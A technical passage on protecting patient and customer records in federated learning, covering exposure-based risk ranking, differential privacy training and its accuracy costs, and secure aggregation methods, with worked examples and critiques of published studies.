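4. Train about 64 reference models of the planned type and size, each on a random half of the people. Keep all of a person's records together, either in or out. For each record, subtract the average score without the person from the average score with them, and divide by the standard deviation. This is the record's exposure, d.
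5. Add up the scores on each person's records within each model and calculate the exposure of the total in the same way. Rank people by this figure or by their most exposed single record, whichever is higher.
6. Move people up the ranking if someone outside the institution probably has an exact copy of their record.

Steps 2 and 3 take little computing and suit an institution that can't yet train reference models. They can only suggest who is at risk, while steps 4 and 5 measure how much the model depends on each person. Ranking records by how well one model predicts them, to save effort, would be a mistake. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* found that the patient histories a model reproduced most closely were short and full of routine laboratory tests, usually with normal results.

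With 64 models, each person is in the training data for about 32 and left out of about 32, so the measured exposure has a standard error of about 0.25. This is accurate enough to find people with an exposure of 2 or 3, but the ranking of people near zero will be mostly due to chance.

Step 6 reflects another result from Truex and colleagues. When they added random noise to the attacker's copy of the target record, the attack's accuracy on one shopping dataset fell from 81% to 56%. Adding the same amount of noise to the data for the shadow models made almost no difference. An exact copy of the record therefore helps an attacker more than accurate comparison data does. For a payment, the other bank usually has an exact copy of the basic details.

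The table applies the ranking to four invented patients. The fourth column gives the share of training runs in which a test would find the patient, with its threshold set to wrongly flag that patient in one run in a thousand. The dialysis patient's exposure is an upper estimate because it assumes that records are independent.

| Patient | Records | Exposure | Found | Who else has a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
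| Rare tumour | 1 | 3.0 | 46% | Insurer |
| Dialysis, three visits a week | 150 | 2.45 | 26% | Insurer |
| Sprained wrist, unusual scanner setting | 1 | 2.0 | 14% | Nobody |
| Sprained wrist, usual setting | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2% | Insurer |

Each of the dialysis patient's records has an exposure of only 0.2, so ranking records individually would have given this patient the same rank as the last patient.

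The ranking is based on the institution's own data, which is the right comparison for judging the risk from a coordinator that sees the institution's updates. To judge the risk from outsiders, the participants can tell each other which of the small groups from step 3 have at least 20 people across the federation. They should not exchange exact counts, because a count of one could identify a patient. The finished ranking also needs protection, since an attacker could use it to choose targets.

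## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Training adds random noise, so the same model could plausibly have resulted with or without a given patient's record. The limit applies to every membership test, including those nobody has invented yet. Training this way usually produces a less accurate model.

### The definition

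Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record removed. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) is a stronger guarantee.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) illustrates ε with a survey method from 1965. Suppose a bank asks people whether they have ever defaulted on a loan. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have defaulted say "yes" 75% of the time, and everyone else does so 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. One answer is weak evidence of whether that person has defaulted, but the bank can still estimate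 the default rate from thousands of answers.

The second number, δ, allows a small probability that the limit fails. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, recommends a δ of at most 1/n for n records. It should be well below that, because a procedure that published one patient's record, chosen at random, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

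Nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken the privacy guarantee unless they use the training records again, so outsiders can query the model as often as they like. Mohammadi and colleagues explain this correctly but later write that repeated queries use up the privacy budget, which is true only of systems that use the records again for each answer.

### Private gradient descent

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes the ordinary training step as follows:

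1. The hospital draws a random batch, in which each of its records has the same small chance q of appearing.
2. It computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each record separately.
3. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any that is longer than a fixed length C:

   g̃ᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

4. It adds up the clipped gradients. To every parameter of the sum it then adds a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σC.
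5. It divides by the batch size B and takes the step:

   θ ← θ − (η/B) · (Σᵢ g̃ᵢ + noise)

If three patients' gradients have lengths 0.5, 1 and 4, and the clipping threshold C is 1, clipping leaves the first two unchanged and scales the third to a quarter of its length. Removing any one patient then changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1. If σ, the *noise multiplier*, is also 1, the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the largest contribution a patient can make in that direction.

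The noise does far less damage in a large batch. Its standard deviation per parameter is 0.33 when divided by three patients and 0.001 when divided by 1,000. A site with three training cases, like Cologne in the earlier example, could hardly learn anything this way.

Training with differential privacy also requires changes to some standard model designs. Mohammadi and colleagues note that developers generally avoid batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each record using averages over the batch, because it interferes with computing each record's gradient separately.

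### Adding up the loss over all rounds

Each step reveals a little about the records, and a federation may take thousands of steps over its rounds. Under *basic composition*, the values of ε add up, so 1,000 steps at 0.1 each come to 100. This limit is valid but very loose. Modern software uses a *privacy accountant*, which tracks the noise more precisely. The total then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the same 1,000 steps come to about 3.

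Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, describe a model trained on shopping records. The model's ε was 8,421 under basic composition and 10 with a modern accountant, although the noise and the actual leakage were the same. Two hospitals can therefore compare their values of ε only if they used similar accounting.

The privacy loss from each training step also depends on the sampling rate q. *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) uses an accounting method in which this loss rises with the square of q and falls with the square of σ. A batch of 100 is a tenth of a dataset of 1,000 patients but a thousandth of a dataset of 100,000, so a hospital with the smaller dataset must add more noise for the same ε.

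A developer who trains for 50 passes over the data and then keeps the model from pass 20 has used the privacy budget for all 50, because the later passes influenced the choice. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri et al., 2026) calculates its budget this way. Retraining on the same patients' records next year, or using them in a second federation, also adds to the total.

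### The limit on any membership test

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models on which a given test would answer "member" for a given record. If the record was in the training data, the chance of that answer is P(M(D) ∈ S), the true-positive rate. If it was not, the chance is P(M(D′) ∈ S), the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

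TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

An attacker who doesn't know the other records must average over the possible training sets. The inequality holds for each set, so it also holds for the average.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can find more than about 2.7% of members when ε is 1, or 20% when ε is 3. When ε is 8, there is practically no limit, because the formula multiplies the false-positive rate by e^ε, which is 2,981.

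The same reasoning limits how sure an attacker can become. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that, when δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. At ε = 3 that factor is about 20, the same as the likelihood ratio of the unusual patient in the earlier LiRA example.

These limits are often too pessimistic, as *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) points out. A single pair of ε and δ describes only one point on a curve that relates the two error rates. When the noise follows a bell curve, the whole curve is

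TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point, and μ is the largest exposure that any record can have, on the scale used earlier to rank records. DP-SGD follows such a curve approximately after many steps. With δ at 10⁻⁵, values of ε of 1, 3 and 8 correspond to μ of about 0.27, 0.72 and 1.67.

| ε | Most members found at 1% FPR, from ε alone | The same, from the whole curve | Highest confidence, starting at 50% | Highest confidence, starting at 1% |
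|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 5.4% | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | No practical limit | 25% | 99.97% | 97% |

The difference between knowing only ε and knowing the whole curve matters most when ε is high. According to the whole curve, at an ε of 8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of finding the unusual patient falls from 46% to at most about 8%. A hospital should therefore ask its software supplier for the noise settings or the curve, as well as ε.

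### Why attacks can fail at high epsilon

Known attacks usually perform much worse than even the tighter limit allows. Erlingsson and colleagues attacked the shopping model with ε = 10 and identified 7.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 5% for random flagging. But they used a simple loss threshold, so their result is weak evidence of how many members LiRA would identify.

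*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the theoretical guarantee "essentially vacuous" at an ε of 7 or more, and offers an explanation for why attacks still fail at those values. Differential privacy is meant to protect even against an attacker who knows every training record except the target's, but a real attacker may know only that the training data came from a certain pool, such as a hospital's patients.

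In one study, the attacker received a list of twice as many people as the training set contained, with half of them drawn at random as members. In one simulation, a mechanism with an ε of 7.5 protected people on that list as well as an ε of 0.1 would. The attacker's best chance of a right answer fell from 99.9% to 52.5%. The mechanism picked one answer from a fixed set, which is much simpler than training a neural network, so the size of the effect may differ for neural networks.

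The protection seen in tests on finished models at high values of ε comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the other records. Participants in a federation have less of this uncertainty, because each knows its own share of the training data and several colluding participants may know most of it. The privacy accounting for DP-SGD also allows for an attacker who sees every noisy step, and insiders are closer to that position than outsiders are. High values of ε are therefore more dangerous against insiders than these tests suggest.

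Lowy and colleagues also found that an attacker's ignorance gives less protection when the data are more spread out, because outliers are easier to identify. Patients with unusual records, who most need protection, are therefore the least likely to benefit from it.

### Protecting a record, a person or an institution

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ by one record, but a patient may have many records. If a patient has five scans in a dataset and ε is 2 for each scan, removing the scans one at a time can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e² each time, and up to e¹⁰ in all. The patient is therefore guaranteed only ε = 10, which by itself is practically no limit. δ also grows by a factor of about 3,400, so a δ of one in a million becomes roughly 0.3%.

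Published privacy guarantees often cover only each record, not all of a patient's records together. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, for example, state that their guarantee covers each radiograph. Their intensive care dataset from Aachen has 193,361 radiographs of 54,176 patients, an average of 3.6 each. An ε of 1 per radiograph is therefore about 3.6 for a patient with the average number, and the guarantee is weaker still for patients whose longer stays produced more radiographs.

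To protect all of a patient's scans together, the hospital samples patients instead of scans and clips each patient's combined gradient. It could also keep only a few scans per patient. Both methods discard some information from people with long histories. Protecting each visit separately would be worse for the dialysis patient with 150 visits, because guaranteeing an overall ε of 3 would require an ε of 0.02 per visit. A bank or broker should likewise protect all of a customer's records together.

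A patient-level guarantee can be weaker than each hospital's ε implies if the patient attended several hospitals in the federation. If three hospitals each train with ε = 2, the patient's guarantee against someone who sees all three hospitals' updates is ε = 6.

Institution-level protection hides whether a hospital took part at all by clipping its entire update and adding enough noise to mask it. This is practical with a million phones, because each one barely affects the average, but not with three hospitals. In the earlier round of training, each hospital moved the shared parameter by between 0.03 and 0.05, while the combined change was only 0.03. Noise large enough to hide one hospital would have obscured that combined change. Hospitals that publicly announce their partnership have little reason to use this protection, though banks or funds might.

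### Where to add the noise

If the *coordinator* adds the noise, participants send clipped sums without noise, and the coordinator adds noise once, to the total. This reduces accuracy the least. It protects patients from outsiders and other participants, but not from the coordinator. It gives record-level protection only if each participant takes a single step per round. After many local steps, the coordinator can clip only whole updates, which gives institution-level protection and requires a lot of noise.

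If each participant adds enough noise to protect its own update, none of them has to trust anyone else. But the noise from K participants accumulates, so its standard deviation in the summed update is √K times as large as when the coordinator adds it, or about 3.2 times as large for ten hospitals.

In a joint scheme, each participant adds a smaller share of the noise, so that the total is just enough. A single update then has too little noise to be revealed safely, so the participants also have to use secure aggregation to mask the individual updates. They have to allow for collusion too, because if nine of ten hospitals subtract their own shares, the noise protecting the tenth is only about a third of what was planned.

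A small federation that includes competitors, or has one as its coordinator, has good reason to add noise at each participant despite the loss of accuracy. *DPFedBank* (He, Lin and Montoya, 2024) proposes this for banks. Each bank trains its model and adds Gaussian noise to the parameters before sending them. The noise is set at Δ/ε or more, where Δ is the most that one change in the data can alter the trained model.

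The standard formula for this kind of noise, which Mohammadi and colleagues give, has another factor:

σ ≥ Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With δ at 10⁻⁵, the missing factor is about 4.8, so a bank that used the proposal's minimum would add roughly a fifth of the noise it needed. Δ is also hard to calculate for a neural network after many steps of training. DP-SGD avoids that problem by clipping gradients and adding noise at every step.

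### The accuracy cost on medical data

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, using 591,884 chest radiographs from five datasets in four countries. They trained models to recognise four conditions and normal radiographs, and varied the models' pretraining. The table shows the average AUC in percent, where random guessing scores 50. The column for ε up to 9 shows the average of their published results for the five datasets.

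| Starting point | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.1 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| Everyday images without labels (DINOv3) | 85.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Other chest radiographs | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Other chest radiographs, learned privately | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 |

At the strictest setting, differential privacy lowered performance by 17.8 points for a model pretrained on photographs but by only 5.1 points for one pretrained on chest radiographs. The choice of pretraining data mattered far more than the choice between an ε of 1 and an ε of 9. Training only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, cut the remaining performance loss by about half on the two datasets where it was tested, from 3.8 to 1.8 points and from 5.5 to 2.5.

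Cyffers criticises this kind of result because pretraining on supposedly public data can make a small ε seem to reduce performance less than it does. The objection applies here because the best models had already learned to recognise the same five labels from 153,255 radiographs of American patients, whom the privacy guarantee did not cover. Some private runs did best after a single pass over the new hospital's data, so they may have learned little from it. The last row of the table partly answers the objection. Protecting the American patients too, at an ε of about 8, lowered performance by another five points but still gave better results than pretraining on either kind of everyday images at the strictest setting.

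None of these models was trained with federated learning. In the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, imaging models generally stayed close to their usual accuracy at an ε of about 10 and often lost a lot of accuracy at about 1. Results for federated models vary. Mehmood and colleagues' brain-scan model fell from 88% accuracy to 78% at an ε of 5.6. Adnan and colleagues' tissue-slide model fell from 82% to 81% at an ε of 2.9, and to 78% at 10. A higher ε means less noise, which should not make a model worse, so differences of a few points in such studies may be due to chance.

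Tabular health records seem to fare worse than chest images. Chin-Cheong and colleagues generated artificial health records, and their AUC fell from 80% to 66% at an ε of 1 and was only 68% at an ε of 10. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* advises eye researchers to report both the privacy budget and its effect on performance, rather than assume the noise is clinically harmless.

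### The accuracy cost on financial data

There is very little published evidence on how much differential privacy reduces the accuracy of models trained on bank records. The nearest figures come from Erlingsson and colleagues' experiment with shopping records, where a simple model sorted customers into 100 types. Its accuracy on the training records was 14% of that achieved by ordinary training at an ε of 1, 71% at 10 and 92% at 100. The model had no pretraining, which explains some of the loss. But a bank may also lack a good starting model, because there is no public collection of payment data comparable to the large ones for images.

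Banks have an advantage in size, because millions of transactions allow large batches and a low sampling rate, which both reduce the harm from noise. Rare events are harder to learn. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a batch of 1,000 contains about one fraud. Clipping limits that fraud's gradient to length C, and with a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of C. Training therefore takes many such batches to learn the pattern. Overall accuracy would hide a failure to learn it, since a model that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time. A bank should therefore measure the share of frauds caught at each ε it considers.

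### Do loose budgets suffice?

Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals can avoid most of the loss of accuracy by accepting a very large ε. They trained models on three medical image collections, starting from random parameters. The first two rows show a correlation score, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The last two rows show how much the model's outline overlaps with the true one, on the same 0 to 100 scale.

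| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 10⁹ or more | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying radiology images | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Finding skin lesions that need treatment | 15.6 | 37.5 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Outlining the liver | 42.8 | 74.7 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Outlining liver tumours | 1.0 | 3.0 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

They then tested whether a malicious coordinator could reconstruct training images if it chose the model's design and set the batch size to one. Without noise, the coordinator recovered every image. With ε at a billion for the skin and liver images, and a trillion for the radiology images, it recovered none. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

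The result is convincing for the reconstruction attacks tested, but it does not extend to membership inference. Reconstruction means choosing among a vast number of possible images, while a membership test has only two possible answers, and the same ε gives less protection when there are fewer answers. In an example from Cyffers, someone reports their favourite of 3,790 emoji through a randomised survey with ε at 9.3. The report is true 75% of the time, so an attacker with no prior knowledge is still wrong in one case out of four. With only two possible answers, the same ε allows a report that is true 99.99% of the time.

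In the attack on skin images at an ε of a billion, the noise multiplier was 0.02. In a model with, say, a million parameters, the total length of the noise is about 20 times the maximum gradient length that clipping allows, which is enough to hide the image. But an attacker who already has the image can compute its gradient and look only in that direction, where the noise is just a fiftieth of the maximum gradient length. With a batch size of one, the attacker would almost certainly recognise the record.

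Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that smaller privacy budgets (ε) remain relevant where a hospital needs protection against membership inference. They say this attack has "very low practical relevance" because the attacker must already have the record. That reasoning does not hold for an immunotherapy model like SCORPIO, where membership reveals a diagnosis that is missing from the record. Ziller and colleagues also warn against treating their results as permission to use any ε, since better attacks may come closer to the theoretical limits.

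A loose privacy budget is much better than none for preventing someone from recovering a scan. But an ε in the billions offers no guarantee against membership inference. For that purpose, ε is useful only up to about 8, and only if the guarantee covers all of a patient's records and the hospital has checked the full curve.

### Whether small groups lose the most

Clipping and noise may reduce accuracy most for small groups. A model learns about a rare condition from a few patients, whose gradients are often large because the model predicts poorly for them. Clipping shrinks those gradients, and there are few of them to outweigh the noise. Differential privacy may therefore reduce accuracy most for the patients whose records are most vulnerable to membership inference.

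Some results support this. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of speech disorders in which differential privacy disproportionately harmed certain age groups. Ziller and colleagues' experiment on liver tumours showed a similar effect, but for a small structure in the image rather than a small group of people. At an ε of 8, the model could outline the liver reasonably well but was useless for the tumour.

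Other evidence suggests that a group's loss of accuracy depends more on how difficult its cases are than on its size. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a multi-institution study that found no correlation between group size and loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell most for rare or clinically complex conditions. At an ε between 5 and 10, differences between groups stayed stable, and some under-represented groups did better with stronger privacy.

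Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' results on radiographs fit this second account better. For models first trained on chest radiographs, training with an ε of 1 lowered the average AUC by 5.1 points and the worst-performing group's AUC by 5.9. The gap between the best and worst age bands grew only from 3.9 to 4.4 points. The worst group was usually people aged 70 or over, who were not a small minority. In the intensive care data, half the radiographs came from people older than 68.

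A smaller gap between groups can also be misleading. For models pretrained on photographs, the gap between age bands narrowed from 6.6 to 6.2 points with differential privacy, but only because accuracy fell sharply in every band, by 17.7 points in the worst group. These comparisons covered age and sex but not race, and only a handful of the 74 studies in the review examined fairness, so the effect of differential privacy on most groups remains unclear.

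*Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* argues that adding the same noise to every image wastes accuracy on less sensitive images and under-protects others. Varying the noise could help, but the amount added to a patient's images must not itself reveal that the patient is unusual. A simpler remedy is to start from a better pretrained model. At an ε of 1, the worst-performing group had an average AUC of 78.2 with a model pretrained on chest radiographs and 61.3 with one pretrained on photographs.

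## Hiding individual updates with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator add up the participants' updates without seeing each one separately. It barely reduces the model's accuracy, because nothing random remains in the total. It also stops attacks such as FedMIA, which need each hospital's own update. But it does not change the total, and the model built from that total still goes to every participant and perhaps to the public.

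### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed the best-known method for phones, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. The coordinator receives updates that look random, but the masks cancel when it adds the updates together.

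In the colorectal cancer example, the three hospitals' weighted updates were +0.05, +0.03 and −0.05. The method uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. With updates counted in hundredths and a limit of 100, Leipzig's −5 becomes 95. Suppose Cologne and Essen share the mask 62, Cologne and Leipzig share 17, and Essen and Leipzig share 88.

| Hospital | Weighted update | Masks | Number sent |
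|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne | 5 | + 62 + 17 | 84 |
| Essen | 3 | − 62 + 88 | 29 |
| Leipzig | 95 | − 17 − 88 | 90 |

The numbers sent add up to 203, which wraps around to 3, or +0.03, the correct total. The coordinator can't infer anything about Cologne's 5 from the 84 it received, because the masks made every number from 0 to 99 equally likely. Without the wrapping, an unusually large masked number would suggest a large update.

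If the participants are numbered and s_uv is the mask that u and v share, participant u sends

yᵤ = xᵤ + Σ_{v>u} s_uv − Σ_{v<u} s_vu (mod R)

where xᵤ is its weighted update and R is the limit at which numbers wrap around.

A real update has millions of parameters, and each needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging millions of random numbers, each pair of hospitals agrees on a short secret key and expands it into as many masks as it needs. The hospitals can also hide their case counts. Each hospital multiplies its update by its count, then masks both the result and the count before sending them. The coordinator divides the total of the multiplied updates by the total count.

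Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that 1,024 participants training a model with about a million parameters would send 1.73 times as much data with secure aggregation as without it. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of participants, which matters for thousands of phones but hardly at all for five hospitals.

### When a hospital drops out

Suppose Leipzig loses its connection after the hospitals have agreed on their masks but before it sends its number. The other two numbers add up to 113, which wraps around to 13. The total should be 8, but it still includes the masks that Cologne and Essen share with Leipzig.

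To prepare for dropouts, each participant splits the key behind its masks into pieces at the start and gives one to each of the others. Any t pieces can rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. When Leipzig drops out, the coordinator collects pieces of its key from the surviving hospitals, rebuilds the two leftover masks (17 + 88 = 105) and subtracts them to get 8.

This repair creates a new risk. If Leipzig was only slow, its 90 may arrive after the coordinator has rebuilt its masks, and the coordinator can then read its update. A dishonest coordinator could also pretend that Leipzig had dropped out. Each participant therefore adds a second mask of its own, which the table leaves out, and distributes pieces of that as well. If a participant drops out, the others help the coordinator remove its shared masks. Otherwise, they help remove its second mask. An honest participant never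 releases both kinds of piece for the same participant.

In a small federation, a dropout can expose the updates of the hospitals that remain. If only Cologne and Essen are left, each can subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's. Setting the threshold t to three would prevent this, but the hospitals would have to repeat every interrupted round.

### Encryption, trusted hardware and a second server

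Homomorphic encryption allows the coordinator to add encrypted updates without decrypting them, but a coordinator that held the decryption key could read every update. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) describes two earlier solutions to this problem. In one, all the participants create the key and decrypt the total together, which takes a lot of resources. In the other, every participant holds the same key, which takes fewer resources, but a participant that obtains another's encrypted update can read it.

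The amount of data each participant sends depends on how many parameters it encrypts together. Paillier encryption, a common choice for adding encrypted numbers, turns each message into 4,096 bits when the key has 2,048 bits. Encrypting every 16-bit parameter separately would make an update 256 times as large. Packing 100 parameters into each message reduces that to about 2.5 times, but a model with 27 million parameters would still require 270,000 encryptions per participant in every round.

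Trusted hardware adds up the updates inside a processor that isolates the calculation from whoever runs the server. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives Intel's SGX as an example and notes that such systems aim for the same guarantee as the cryptographic methods. Participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program running on the chip, and a flaw in the chip or the program could expose every update at once. Swift's design for the payments trial reduces this risk by combining isolated hardware with secure aggregation.

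A federation can also divide each update between two servers. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a system for detecting intrusions in oilfield networks, each site splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. A coordinator that saw the whole updates could estimate each site's mix of attack types, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. With one server's parts alone, the correlation was zero. When the two servers colluded, their estimates were as accurate as the coordinator's.

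| Method | Whom participants must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks | Enough of the other participants not to collude | Up to about twice the data, and extra messages to handle dropouts |
| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever holds the decryption key | Heavy computation, and joint decryption if no single party holds the key |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the program's authors | Special servers, and checks on the program they run |
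| Two servers | The two operators not to collude | A second independent operator |

Pairwise masks are the natural starting point for most hospital federations because the participants already know one another and are few enough that the masks add little work. Competing banks may prefer to use two independent operators rather than rely on their rivals not to collude.

### How far a total dilutes one record

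Suppose a hospital with 500 records belongs to a federation with 100,000. If it takes one training step over all its records, each record accounts for 1/500 of its update. The hospital's weight in the federation is 500/100,000, so the record's share of the weighted total is

(500 / 100,000) × (1 / 500) = 1 / 100,000

The record's signal is therefore 200 times smaller in the total than in the hospital's own update.

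Averaging over more records shrinks a patient's signal by a factor of 200, but it also reduces the random variation that hides the signal. If the records are independent, the variation shrinks by a factor of √200, or about 14, so the ratio of signal to variation also falls by a factor of about 14. A patient whose exposure is 3 in the hospital's own update would then have an exposure of about 0.2 in the total. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a test would find this patient 46% of the time from the hospital's update, but only 0.2% of the time from the total.

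Large hospitals benefit much less. For one that holds 90,000 of the 100,000 records, secure aggregation would reduce the same patient's exposure only from 3 to about 2.8. The attacker also sees a new total every round. If each round gave independent evidence, 200 totals would reveal as much as one update from the smaller hospital. Real rounds reuse the same records, so the attacker would probably need more than 200.

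In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) measured how combining sites' results affects membership inference. They divided gene activity data from the blood cells of 261 people, 162 of whom had lupus, among simulated sites. Each site summarised the main patterns in its data, and the attacker checked how well a summary could reproduce a given person's profile. The attack reached an AUC of 0.91 with the sites' separate summaries and 0.61 with the merged one. For separate summaries, the AUC was higher when sites were smaller, rising from 0.61 at 130 people per site to 0.98 at 20.

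These figures support the dilution argument, but the coordinator might learn more in practice. Faes and colleagues simulated secure aggregation instead of running it, and adding up the sites' summaries would not produce the merged summary they attacked. To produce it, the coordinator would need either the separate summaries or the sum of much larger tables, which contains more information than the merged summary.

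### Two tests on brain scans

Mitrovska, Safari and colleagues (2024), in *Secure federated learning for Alzheimer's disease detection*, trained and tested a model on MRI scans from 618 people, 166 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. They set aside scans from 100 people for testing, half with the disease, and divided the rest in several ways among two, three or four simulated hospitals. To hide its updates, each hospital split its model into random-looking parts and shared them with the other hospitals.

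With three similar hospitals, average accuracy was 83.3% for pooled training, 82.9% for ordinary federated averaging and 82.1% with secure aggregation. Across the six arrangements that used it, secure aggregation lowered accuracy by 0 to 0.8 points compared with ordinary federated averaging. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Secure aggregation can reduce accuracy because it rounds the parameters.

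They then tested an attack by the coordinator, using a shadow model trained on separate scans. The attack succeeded against the pooled model and ordinary federated averaging. With secure aggregation, the coordinator could not use it to determine which scans came from a particular hospital.

Secure aggregation hid which hospital a scan came from, but not whether the scan was in the training data. Mitrovska and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who did not care which hospital held a scan should, in theory, do as well as against the pooled model. This is a serious limitation for this federation because the hospitals in the attack experiment had the same mix of patients, so knowing the hospital would tell an attacker nothing more about the diagnosis.

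Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) tested FedMIA in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*. Their model turns an MRI scan of the head into an artificial CT scan for planning radiotherapy, so the patient doesn't need a real one. They trained the model for 20 rounds across four centres with 79 patients in total, and tested it on 23 patients from a fifth centre.

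| Centre | Patients | AUC with secure aggregation | Image error without it | Image error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.23 | 92.9 | 87.0 |
| B | 14 | 0.46 | 122.9 | 121.2 |
| C | 21 | 0.56 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| D | 29 | 0.54 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

Without secure aggregation, the attack's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 at every centre. Hiding the updates did not increase the errors in the artificial scans, measured in the units CT scanners use for density. Raggio and colleagues also measured no computing or communication overhead from secure aggregation with four centres.

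The 0.23 at centre A does not show better protection than 0.5, because an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.77. Correctly masked updates contain no information, so the score is most likely due to chance in a very small sample. Anyone repeating the test should check whether the reversed attack still works.

The experiment confirms that FedMIA fails without individual updates, but it does not show how much an attack designed for the total of the updates would reveal. In a federation this small, such an attack could reveal a lot. Centre A holds 15 of the 79 patients, so by the dilution calculation an exposure of 3 would fall only to about 1.3 there, and to about 1.8 at centre D.

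Hiding the updates also makes it harder to detect a participant that sends bad ones. When Raggio and colleagues replaced centre C's training data with noise, the image error at the other three training centres rose from 69–119 to 504–842. Taking the median of the centres' parameters instead of the average kept the error at 89–118. They call the median and secure aggregation complementary, but a coordinator cannot calculate a median from a total. Using both requires trusted hardware or more elaborate cryptography. In *PVBRF-ID*, for example, two servers can check a hidden update, and the check reveals only whether to accept it.

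### No strong guarantee

Two theoretical studies examine how much protection a participant gets from the other participants' updates alone. The more favourable result comes from Elkordy and colleagues, who derive an upper limit on the information that the sum of the updates can reveal about one participant's data. This limit falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of participants. In an experiment with 20 participants training on small photographs, the leak was below 5% of the information in a batch, but it grew with the number of rounds.

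That is reassuring about reconstruction, which requires a lot of information, but much less so about membership, which is a single yes or no. One part of their limit for a single round is

(d/2) · ln(N / (N − 1))

where N is the number of participants and d is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. With 20 participants and 1,000 directions, this part alone allows a leak of 37 bits, and a membership answer takes up only one. The proof also assumes that all participants draw their data from the same population, which hospitals seldom do.

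Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. They treated the other participants' updates as the noise in differential privacy, and asked whether the coordinator could tell which of two possible updates a participant had sent. The coordinator simulated 25,000 updates to learn how they normally vary, then applied a likelihood-ratio test to the total from the first round.

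With between 60 and 90 participants and a small model of people's incomes, both error rates could be as low as 0.5%. That corresponds to an exposure of about 5.2. Adding participants helped little. Ngo and colleagues explain that updates vary in many directions, and the others' updates can't hide all of them. If updates can take any value up to a given size, the exposure of the most distinguishable pair is at least

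Δ ≥ 2√(d/n)

where d is now the number of parameters and n is the number of other participants. Getting Δ down to 1 would take at least four times as many other participants as parameters. Even their small model for recognising handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters, would need 31,400.

The paper's title overstates the risk to individual patients. The coordinator had to distinguish two whole updates, chosen because they were especially easy to tell apart, rather than two updates that differed by one record. Each participant in the income experiment held about 300 records. If records are independent, replacing one of them changes a one-step update about a seventeenth as much as replacing them all, which would reduce an exposure of 5.2 to about 0.3. An unusual record could be far more exposed, and later rounds would give the coordinator more evidence. Ngo and colleagues therefore show that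 secure aggregation offers no strong guarantee, but they don't show that a coordinator can usually find individual patients in the total.

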